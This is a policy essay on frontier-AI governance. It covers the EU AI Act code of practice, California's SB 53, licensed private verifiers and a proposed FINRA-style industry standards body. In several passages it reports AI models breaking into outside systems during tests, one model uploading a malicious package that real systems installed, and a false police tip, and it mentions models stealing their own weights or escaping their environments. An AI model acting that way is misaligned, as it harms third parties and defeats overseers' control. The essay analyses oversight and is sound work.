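The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list. A later list, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21 names, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and the three labs behind SAFA. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

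Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said it created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

In November 2025, Interface still thought it unclear whether a company could adopt only part of the code, although the Commission had already accepted xAI's signature on a single chapter. Choosing whole chapters gives a company much less freedom than the disinformation code, which let platforms drop individual measures. A lab that dislikes the rules on outside testing, for example, cannot reject them and sign the rest of the safety chapter.

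### What the safety chapter requires

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments. The starting point is something the labs already had, a safety framework. The code names four risks that every framework must cover:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
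- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers

For each of these dangers, the lab defines measurable tiers, at least one of which must be beyond what the model can do. Suppose a lab's cyber tiers are finding known software flaws, finding unknown ones, and breaking into well-defended systems without help. If its next model reaches the third tier, the lab has to define a fourth. It must also estimate when a model will pass the highest tier its models have reached so far.

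The lab then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for problems such as tests that underestimate the model. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the answer is yes. The measure containing this rule makes no exception for a lab whose rivals have gone ahead, whereas OpenAI added one to its own framework in April 2025. However, each lab writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and could try to include such an exception. It would have to justify the criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

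The chapter's main weakness is that the lab still sets its own pass mark, much as a platform supplies the benchmarks for its DSA audit. Its biggest improvement on a purely voluntary framework is disclosure to the AI Office, which receives the lab's framework without redactions, along with a record of how and why the lab changed it. Before releasing a model, the lab also sends the AI Office a report with its reasons for going ahead, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and all the relevant test results. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

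The report must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, but five are unlikely to reveal a rare failure. Anthropic found its first three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, and five random samples would almost certainly have missed them. The lab must also send any run that matters to understanding a risk, but it can send only the ones it has noticed. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

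The code gives outside testers some protection. After release, labs must give independent testers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. A lab may not retaliate against testers who follow its disclosure rules, and those rules can't normally delay publication by more than 30 working days. These terms are better than the ones METR accepted in October, under which Anthropic could have vetoed its review. However, METR was reviewing a risk report, whereas the code protects people who test models.

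The security rules require a lab to protect its model weights at least against insiders and against an outside group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The definition of an insider threat includes an AI model trying to steal its own weights. The rules exempt models that are less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would have little reason to steal them.

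Labs must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, with deadlines that depend on the harm:

| What the model was involved in | Time for the first report, once the lab knows |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

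Anthropic identified its three break-ins by 24 July 2026. If they counted as serious breaches, its first report was due by about 29 July, a day before it told the public. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew of the break-ins, a problem Samwald and colleagues partly anticipated. The code requires labs to keep records from the beginning because evidence of an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time a lab learns of it.

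### What a signature is worth in law

A lab that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, but following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Article 55(2) of the Act grants a presumption of conformity only to labs that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission had not requested a standard for these models when the code came out.

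Suppose the Commission doubts that a lab's tests for cyber risk are good enough. If the lab followed a harmonised standard on such tests, the Commission has to accept that the lab complied unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the lab followed the code, the Commission will probably begin by checking whether the lab kept its commitments, but can still conclude that the tests fell short of the law. A company that signed nothing, such as Meta, has to show that its own methods are adequate.

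Under Article 55(2), signatories of the code do not get a presumption of conformity, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. CSET incorrectly writes that they do.

| | DSA code of conduct | AI Act code of practice | Harmonised standard under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | Companies and other participants | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | European standards bodies |
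| What does following it bring? | It may count as an appropriate measure against a risk | A way to demonstrate compliance | A presumption of conformity for the duties it covers |
| What if a company stays out? | It must still reduce the risk, and refusing an invitation without explanation may count against it | It must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance | It can rely on the code or on other adequate means |
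| Does the law require a yearly independent audit of commitments? | Yes, for designated services, except under accessibility codes | No | No |

The AI Act puts more pressure on companies to sign its code than the DSA does, because the Act itself requires non-signatories to show that they comply by other means. The Commission has also said it will trust signatories more and may send more requests for information to companies outside the code. Keeping commitments under the code can reduce a fine.

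The DSA has stricter compliance checks. A designated service pays outside auditors to examine every commitment it signed, whereas a lab assesses once a year whether it has kept to its own framework. The lighter checks may have made labs more willing to sign. LinkedIn gave "auditing challenges" as a reason for dropping measures from the disinformation code, and labs that signed the safety chapter faced no yearly audit. Without those audits, the AI Office has to find more of the problems itself.

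### The Commission's first inquiries

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly turnover, half the maximum under the DSA.

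The summer's break-ins gave the AI Office an early occasion to use these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name the companies, but said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether labs run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

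Britain's AI Security Institute depends on the companies' goodwill for access, but the EU's AI Office could insist on access if their voluntary answers did not satisfy it. That power is probably the most useful thing the AI Act has added so far.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both labs, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. So as of 6 December, there was no formal investigation and no finding that either company had broken the law.

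The Commission may also find that the AI Act does not cover the break-ins, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but several lawyers had doubted this in October.

The code makes the dispute more awkward for the labs, because OpenAI and Anthropic made promises about a stage of development that the Act may not cover. Signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development before release, and they commit to tracking serious incidents over the same period. Kaplan's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act has some basis, although the summer's events suggest that the drafters were right to include development before release. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the Commission could not fine a lab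 just for breaking these promises, because a commitment under the code does not create a new legal duty.

The exemption would be harder to use for the false police tip. Anthropic had been selling Claude Haiku 4.5 for months by then, and the argument for exempting research is weaker once a model is on the market. But all these events except the later disclosures happened before August 2026, so the labs may also dispute whether the Commission can punish them for that period.

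In early September, while the Commission was looking into the incidents, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety standards in the EU, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026). They said industry practices could change quickly enough to deal with cyber risks and, if developed alongside government oversight, could prevent a "race to the bottom". They also wanted more coordination on the pace of development.

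This request is more modest than the reported plan for SAFA, which has no public supervisor, but in the EU the labs cannot avoid having a regulator. The argument about speed is reasonable, since the experts who wrote the code in 2025 could not have known what would go wrong in 2026. The legal effect, however, would depend on how the industry's standards were used. As informal good practice, they would help the AI Office judge whether a lab was keeping up. If European standards bodies turned them into a harmonised standard and the Commission accepted it, any lab that followed it would have a presumption of conformity, so the labs would have more to gain from a weak standard than they had from a weak code.

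### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes the labs' own promises enforceable. It passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any important change within 30 days. It must publish a report when it releases a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report a serious danger. (OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security months before the break-in at Hugging Face. A law like this gives people in their position somewhere to go besides their managers.)

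California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own published framework or makes a false statement about its risks. The state does not approve the framework or set how safe a model has to be. By comparison, the maximum fine under the AI Act for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The Californian penalty is too small to deter a large lab by itself, so the law depends heavily on publicity and on the labs not wanting to be caught.

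Making labs' safety frameworks legally binding also gives labs a reason to promise less. Suppose one lab promises in its framework to run 20 specific tests before every release, and another promises "appropriate testing". If each runs 18 tests, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. A platform that drops its hardest measures before a DSA audit is responding to the same incentive. California can counter this incentive only by requiring a minimum level of detail.

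*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November study of the law by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes that as one of the choices the state still faces. Under the law, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The study defends this approach on the grounds that rules written too early may lock in methods that do not work, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. A law that mainly produces evidence can help with both problems, provided somebody uses the evidence.

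The law's first year produced more evidence of AI's dangers than of the law's success. Models found unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission, risks that had previously been hypothetical. New York and Illinois adopted similar frameworks. The Carnegie study focuses more on how to carry out the law than on measuring its effects, and it does not compare how labs behaved with and without the law. It concludes that California needs to improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that could fully automate AI research.

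California's law leaves a gap in incident reporting. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but the definition as passed in 2025 mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody was hurt when Claude uploaded a malicious package that 15 real systems installed, so it is doubtful that Anthropic had to report it to California. The EU's code fits such a case much better because it has a separate category for cybersecurity breaches.

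The study's list of contributors is a small example of how scarce expertise is. Since working on it, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves don't discredit the study, but a state that needs independent experts has to compete for them with the companies it wants to check.

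### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way to get round the state's lack of expertise. In what they call regulatory markets, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete on price and the quality of their methods. The government supervises the regulators and takes away the licence of any that fail to achieve the required results.

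For example, the government could require that a model almost never help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. One private regulator might test this with teams of biologists and another with automated attacks, and a lab would pick whichever regulator met the target with less delay. A private regulator can also switch quickly to a better method, and has a commercial reason to do so, while an ordinary agency would have to choose a method in advance and rewrite its rules to change it.

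California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, is a voluntary version. Under the original bill, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature passed SB 53 that year but not SB 813. The need SB 813 was meant to address remains, since the Carnegie study still lists evaluation as something California has to strengthen. The idea is also before Congress, in the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act.

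Critics worry that verifiers would compete by being lenient. Suppose a strict verifier's extra tests and delays would cost a lab $30 million, and a lax one's only $5 million. If both certificates give the same legal protection, the lab would be willing to pay the lax verifier up to $25 million more. Credit-rating agencies were in a similar position before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold risky mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Technology companies can change auditors too, as X did when it replaced a critical DSA auditor, whatever its reasons were.

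Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. If lax work brings a verifier an extra $10 million and losing its licence would cost it $100 million, honest work pays as long as the chance of losing the licence is above 10%. But the government has to be able to tell which verifiers are lax, which is hard because the disasters they are supposed to prevent are rare. If the labs under a careful verifier have a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and those under a careless one 3%, then after five years the careful verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record and the careless one 86%. Five years of records are therefore too little evidence for the government to decide safely whether a verifier should keep its licence.

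The government would therefore have to inspect the verifiers' work directly, perhaps by having its own staff repeat a sample of their tests. This would require some of the public expertise that the market was supposed to make unnecessary, though far less than testing every model would. The government could also assign verifiers to labs instead of letting the labs choose. That would remove most of the reward for leniency, but also some of the competition that was meant to produce better tests. Losing that competition would probably be acceptable for a danger like loss of control, which is so hard to measure that a lab could not easily tell a better test from an easier one.

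## Designing a self-regulatory body for frontier AI

A single private body, FINRA, regulates nearly all American brokers, so they cannot choose a more lenient verifier. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI, and the three labs behind SAFA have since taken FINRA as their model. But FINRA relies on a federal law for almost everything it does, and the labs have no such law.

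### How FINRA works

Federal law requires almost every firm that buys and sells securities for the public to belong to FINRA. Members fund it through fees that rise with their revenue, staff and trading. Industry representatives sit on its board, but public governors must outnumber them, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

Suppose a broker in Ohio sells risky bonds to retired customers because the bonds pay him a high commission. FINRA examines its members regularly, and riskier firms more often. Its examiners can demand the firm's emails and trading records, and anyone who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. If the records show the bonds were unsuitable for these customers, FINRA can bring charges before a hearing panel. The panel can fine the firm, bar the broker or expel the firm, which then has to stop trading with the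 public. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court.

The SEC can reduce or cancel a penalty when it hears an appeal. It also controls the rules. FINRA has to submit its proposed rules to the SEC, which usually publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can even rewrite FINRA's rules itself or, in an extreme case, take away its registration. (Some brokers have challenged parts of this system in court.)

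Congress did not require securities dealers to join a self-regulatory association until 1983, but much of the earlier pressure to join also came from a statute. Investment bankers formed a voluntary association in 1936, but it could not discipline dealers who ignored it. In 1938 Congress let such associations register with the SEC, and FINRA's predecessor did so the following year. Dealers could still stay out, but the law allowed members to deny them the trade discounts that members gave one another. Without that permission, competitors who jointly refused the discounts would have risked breaking antitrust law.

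### What the labs' leaders proposed

The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all want outsiders to test the most capable models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They disagree about whether the government should have the final word.

| | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Sam Altman, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | FINRA | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites |
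| Who would be in charge? | A federal agency | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | An international forum led by the United States |
| How would it get companies to comply? | It could block a release from its first day | Reviews would start as voluntary and could later become a condition of selling in the US | It would certify companies and countries, and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage |

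Amodei's essay came about a month before Hassabis's, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI had also published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

Amodei's comparison to the aviation regulator fits best, because deciding whether a new aircraft design is safe enough to fly is close to deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. FINRA mostly checks how brokers treat their customers and does not have to judge whether a new product could cause a disaster. Hassabis borrows its structure and funding so that a regulator can hire experts with the industry's money. The atomic energy agency can inspect only countries that have agreed to inspections, and it cannot fine anyone, so Altman's version needs models and markets as leverage.

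### Hassabis's plan in detail

The most detailed plan for a self-regulatory body is Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July. Under this plan, the body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, regardless of where it comes from or whether its developer releases the weights. Models below the thresholds, including most from startups and universities, would be exempt.

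The developer of a frontier model would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with national security tests. The body would write its first tests with the labs, but later it would write its own and keep them secret, because a lab that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer.

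Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them would become compulsory for any frontier model on the American market. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests had met that standard. If the labs had a veto, they could keep the reviews voluntary for years by pointing to flaws in the tests, which will always have some. They would find it harder to delay a fixed date or a federal agency's decision.

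The 30-day period is also unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that labs would submit models "at least 30 days" before release, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days". His wording sets no minimum, so a lab that submitted a model two days before release would have taken part.

A bigger gap is that a review before release may come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, so a body that first saw a model a month before its release might have had no chance to prevent the break-in. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want the labs to guarantee access to internal systems as well, under multi-year agreements. They also advise certifying how a lab tests and monitors its models rather than one version of a model, which the lab may change a week later. This would suit AI better than a pass mark, though it risks repeating a weakness of some DSA audits, in which a company could satisfy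 the auditors by writing a policy.

Under the plan, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the dangers became serious enough. FINRA has never needed such a power. A federally supervised body backed by statute might be able to coordinate a slowdown legally, but a private one would face antitrust problems.

### How the federal plan stalled

When the proposals reached the White House, the Trump administration publicly opposed anything like a licensing agency for AI, but its officials privately admitted that they could not leave the labs entirely alone, according to Axios. They had already intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A standing body would at least have given the labs a procedure they could plan around.

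Fortune called Hassabis's idea politically astute because the body would be at arm's length from the government, voluntary at first and funded by the labs. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis described his talks with the administration as "very positive" and wanted the body to be working before the end of the year. Three days after he published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that followed the same model.

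The draft executive order then stalled, either because it lacked support inside the administration or because the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. It was separate from the order on AI innovation and security that the White House issued on 1 June. 李 adds that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. Congress was also moving slowly ahead of the November elections.

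The government's own testing centre, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could not take over. It tests models under voluntary agreements with the labs and has no legal power to demand a test (AI Governance Handbook, *Frontier Models*). Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

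The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the labs' discussions began before Amodei publicly called, on 12 September, for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. If Meta's opposition did help to stop the federal plan, the result may not suit Meta, because three of its competitors are now designing the rules. A public supervisor could have heard Meta's objections to a rule, but these competitors have no obligation to listen.

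### What is known about SAFA

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that SAFA had launched, and most of what is known about its planned standards for testing, incident reports and auditors dates from late September.

The working group has discussed several candidates for chief executive or chair. 李 lists Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. The labs have approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. He held his White House role until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group had not contacted everyone on the list, and some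 candidates may have dropped out.

The two candidates for scientific adviser show how hard it is to find an expert with no ties to the industry or its reviewers. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR. If METR later audited labs under SAFA's standards, it would be applying standards that she had helped to write. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the field very well and could step back from decisions that involve their other roles, but SAFA would need a rule requiring them to do so.

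Much of the design was still undecided in September:

| Question | What the reports say |
|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | SAFA would set the benchmarks that decide this |
| Who can be a member? | Undecided |
| Would SAFA test models itself? | The working group was still discussing it |
| How would it divide the work with CAISI? | Some members want to add tests to CAISI's, but nothing is settled |
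| What happens to a member that breaks the rules? | The labs have not set out any enforcement powers |

The choice of benchmarks would affect which developers SAFA covers. If SAFA used general tests of reasoning and coding, it would cover the big labs' main models but might miss a small model trained on virus genomes, which could fail every coding test and still be dangerous. If it used a broader set of tests, it would bring in many small developers who have no part in writing the standards.

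Doing its own tests would make SAFA less dependent on what the labs report. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body that sees every lab's unreleased models, and knows which of them can break into a power company's network, would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. FINRA's examinations have never produced secrets of that kind. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which results the public sees, which only the lab sees and which the government classifies. SAFA cannot arrange for classified results alone, because only the government can give its staff security clearance.

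Timing is also a problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Even on its most optimistic schedule, SAFA would only be starting then, so the labs will probably choose their first auditors before SAFA has decided who is qualified. It would then have to either accept those firms or reject auditors its own founders had chosen.

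According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation mainly to answer public worries. SAFA could dispel the suspicion that it is such an organisation by doing something the Forum apparently cannot, such as publicly penalising one of its own founders.

### Which powers need a statute

A private body can get much of its authority from contracts. Its members can agree in advance to follow its rules, open their files and pay fines, as football clubs do when they join a league. But these contracts don't bind a company that never joins, and a member may resign when it gets a penalty it dislikes.

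| Power | How FINRA has it | Could SAFA have it without a statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies join | Federal law requires membership | No, though customers or insurers might insist on it |
| Write rules | The law allows it, and the SEC can reject or change them | Yes, for members, and nobody outside has to approve them |
| Demand records and access | A member that refuses can lose its right to trade | Yes, if the labs agree to it, but they can leave |
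| Impose fines | Members must pay or face suspension | Yes, by contract, but they can leave |
| Put a company out of business | An expelled firm cannot legally trade with the public | No |
| Ban a person from the industry | FINRA can bar individuals | No, and labs that jointly refused to hire someone would risk an antitrust claim |
| Avoid lawsuits over its decisions | Courts protect FINRA from damages claims when it acts as a regulator | No |
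| Offer an appeal to a public body | The SEC, then the federal courts | No, though it could provide for private arbitration |

Contracts could go further if members paid a deposit that they would lose by cheating or by resigning during an investigation. Suppose a new model would earn a lab $20 million a day more than its old one. The lab would gain $600 million by skipping a 30-day review. SAFA would always notice, because the release is public, so the deposit would only have to exceed $600 million. If the lab instead gained the same amount by training its model on leaked test questions, and was caught only one time in four, the deposit would have to exceed $2.4 billion.

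A lab that agreed to such terms would make a far more convincing promise than any in its safety framework. The founders have not announced any such terms, and they might not be able to enforce them. American courts are often unwilling to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the harm it is meant to cover, a limit that does not apply in the same way to a regulator's fines.

The federal government could help, without waiting for Congress, by buying AI only from labs with a SAFA certificate. A lab that left SAFA would then lose its government contracts, which would give SAFA some of the power over its members that the nuclear insurer has over utilities. But the government would be using public money to enforce rules that no public body had approved, which is a worse arrangement than FINRA's. In return, it should ask for the power to reject SAFA's rules, much as the SEC can reject FINRA's.

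The source of funding matters more for SAFA than for FINRA, because the SEC reviews FINRA's rules and SAFA has no equivalent reviewer. Nguyen and colleagues want no industry money to go into writing the standards. FINRA would not meet this condition either, since its members pay for the staff who write its rules. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the labs would pay for shared testing tools, while public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Without a reviewer like the SEC, SAFA has a stronger case than FINRA for outside funding, though it is unclear who would provide it year after year.

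### Agreements between rivals

Antitrust law restricts what SAFA can do even with willing members. American courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which asks whether an agreement does competition more harm than good. As a rough guide, SAFA's possible activities would run from safe to risky like this:

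| What the labs agree to do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about a flaw that attackers are using | Low |
| Run the same safety tests before release | Fairly low, if the tests do not single out a rival |
| Refuse to deal with a company that has no SAFA certificate | High |
| Hold back new models for six months | High |

Antitrust law may prohibit labs from agreeing to slow down, even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Labs that agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

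A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, which may have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several chief executives calling for caution in the same month is not one. But the case gives the labs' lawyers a reason to be wary of any joint document that mentions the pace of AI development.

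In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether Congress should exempt the labs from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought government guidance would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the labs' wish for an exemption "a ruse".

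A letter would be quick to obtain, but it would not stop customers or competitors from suing. A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection. It guarantees that they are judged under the rule of reason, and it limits the damages they can owe if they notify the government of their work. To qualify, a body has to be open, balance the interests of different groups and offer an appeal. SAFA, which reportedly has three founders and has not decided on membership, might not meet those conditions. The law also does not protect the companies that take part in a standards body.

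*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July to create a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats. The bill would mostly protect the activity in the first row of the table, which is already the safest. It may still be worth passing if cautious lawyers are delaying urgent warnings. It would not protect a joint slowdown, and probably should not, since competitors ought not to decide by themselves when the public gets a new technology. If a slowdown is necessary, a public authority can order it, and the labs can then comply without making an agreement with each other.

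FINRA mostly avoids these problems because the SEC supervises it. Before that supervision was complete, the New York Stock Exchange told its members to cut their private wire connections to a Texas dealer, without giving him a reason or a hearing. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that this broke antitrust law, partly because no public agency could review the exchange's decision. Without a supervisor, SAFA would be in the same position if it told its members to stop dealing with an uncertified company. A supervisor would both restrain SAFA and let it punish companies with much less fear of being sued.

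### Developers of open models

Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably be outside SAFA's first round of evaluations. This would initially spare them the cost of testing. But 李 reports that SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough, and by then other companies would have written the standards.

Those standards could rule out open models without mentioning them. Suppose SAFA requires every developer to cut off a user who tries to make a biological weapon. OpenAI can close the user's account, but a developer whose model is running on the user's own computer has no way to comply. SAFA could instead require that a model not give a novice useful help with a weapon, even after someone has removed its safeguards. That rule would apply to both developers. It would be much harder to meet with an open model, because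 anyone who has the weights can try to remove the safeguards, but that difficulty comes from a real difference in risk, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Competitors have abused private standard-setting before. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the plastic proposal lost 394 to 390. The steel makers also argued that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, which made it hard to separate their concern for safety from their interest in selling steel. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against the largest of these companies.

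Hassabis would give open-source developers seats on the board and let any organisation qualify as a frontier lab. The seats would help these developers object to a rule like the one on closing accounts before it took effect, but would not be enough if the large labs could always outvote them. Requiring SAFA to explain in writing why a rule has to work differently for open models would probably protect small developers better than one or two votes, because a court or regulator could later check the explanation.

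Even if SAFA includes open-model developers, a foreign developer can ignore it and put its model online for Americans to download. Hassabis's compulsory stage would make that illegal on the US market, but it needs a statute, which would be difficult to enforce against individuals using their own computers. The founders can fairly say that this is no reason to leave their own models untested.

### Gates, Clegg and the case for starting anyway

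The most general objection is that companies should not police themselves at all. In September Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam, according to Stan. Meta would probably be outside SAFA, but Clegg's argument does not depend on that.

A defender of SAFA can agree with Gates that private standards are "not enough" and still support them as one part of a larger system. The labs themselves first asked for federal oversight, and as long as the government is not ready to act, the choice is between private standards and none. FINRA's history offers some support for starting this way, because a voluntary association came first and Congress gave it powers two years later. However, the bankers were already subject to a new law and supervised by a new agency, the SEC, while the White House has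 told the labs to sort it out among themselves.

Other governments may not accept an American industry body either. In late September, the EU and 21 countries asked for international oversight of the most advanced AI, as Stan also reported. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that officials in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo will let a body funded by American companies set international standards, and they propose reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. They also think the public will distrust a body that tests for cyberattacks but ignores people's worries about issues such as jobs and privacy.

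The founders could meet part of the objection in SAFA's charter, without a statute. The charter could commit members to accept a public supervisor as soon as one exists and, until then, to send CAISI every test result and incident report. It could also bar changes to these clauses without the consent of the board's independent members. These commitments would make it harder for the labs to cite SAFA later as a reason not to have a regulator. All three labs have already called for federal involvement, so they would have trouble explaining why they had left the commitments out.

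## Testing whether a private regime answers to the public

Even with a good charter, SAFA would have no public supervisor at first. People outside the labs would need another way to learn what it had decided and to object to decisions they thought were wrong. Public accountability can fail at any step from disclosing a decision to changing it.

Suppose the head of computer security at a hospital fears that a new AI model will help criminals break into her network. She isn't the lab's customer and has no contract with it. Four tests show how far a regime answers to people like her:

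| Test | What she would need |
|---|---|
| See | Free access to the rules, and enough evidence to tell whether the lab followed them |
| Take part | A real chance to influence the rules before they are final |
| Challenge | Someone independent who has to consider her complaint and give reasons |
| Force a change | A body answerable to the public that can change the rule or stop the lab |

The tests depend on one another. People can't challenge a decision they have never heard of, and a successful complaint achieves little if nobody can act on it. Companies find disclosure the easiest to offer, because they can publish a document and still make every decision themselves.

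Some evidence should stay secret. Publishing a report on exactly how a model breaks into hospital networks would help criminals more than hospitals. A regime that keeps such a report secret can still do reasonably well on the first test if a public body reads it on the public's behalf and can act on what it finds.

### American courts and private power

American courts have limited private rule-making mainly to protect companies from their competitors. Under a 1935 law, the producers of two thirds of the country's coal could agree with representatives of most miners on maximum working hours, which then bound the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) because it let some companies regulate others whose interests might conflict with theirs. In 1940 the Court upheld a revised coal law under which industry boards could only propose minimum prices,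 and a federal agency could reject or change them.

The private nondelegation doctrine generally requires a government body to supervise any private body that a statute gives a regulatory role, as National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) explains.

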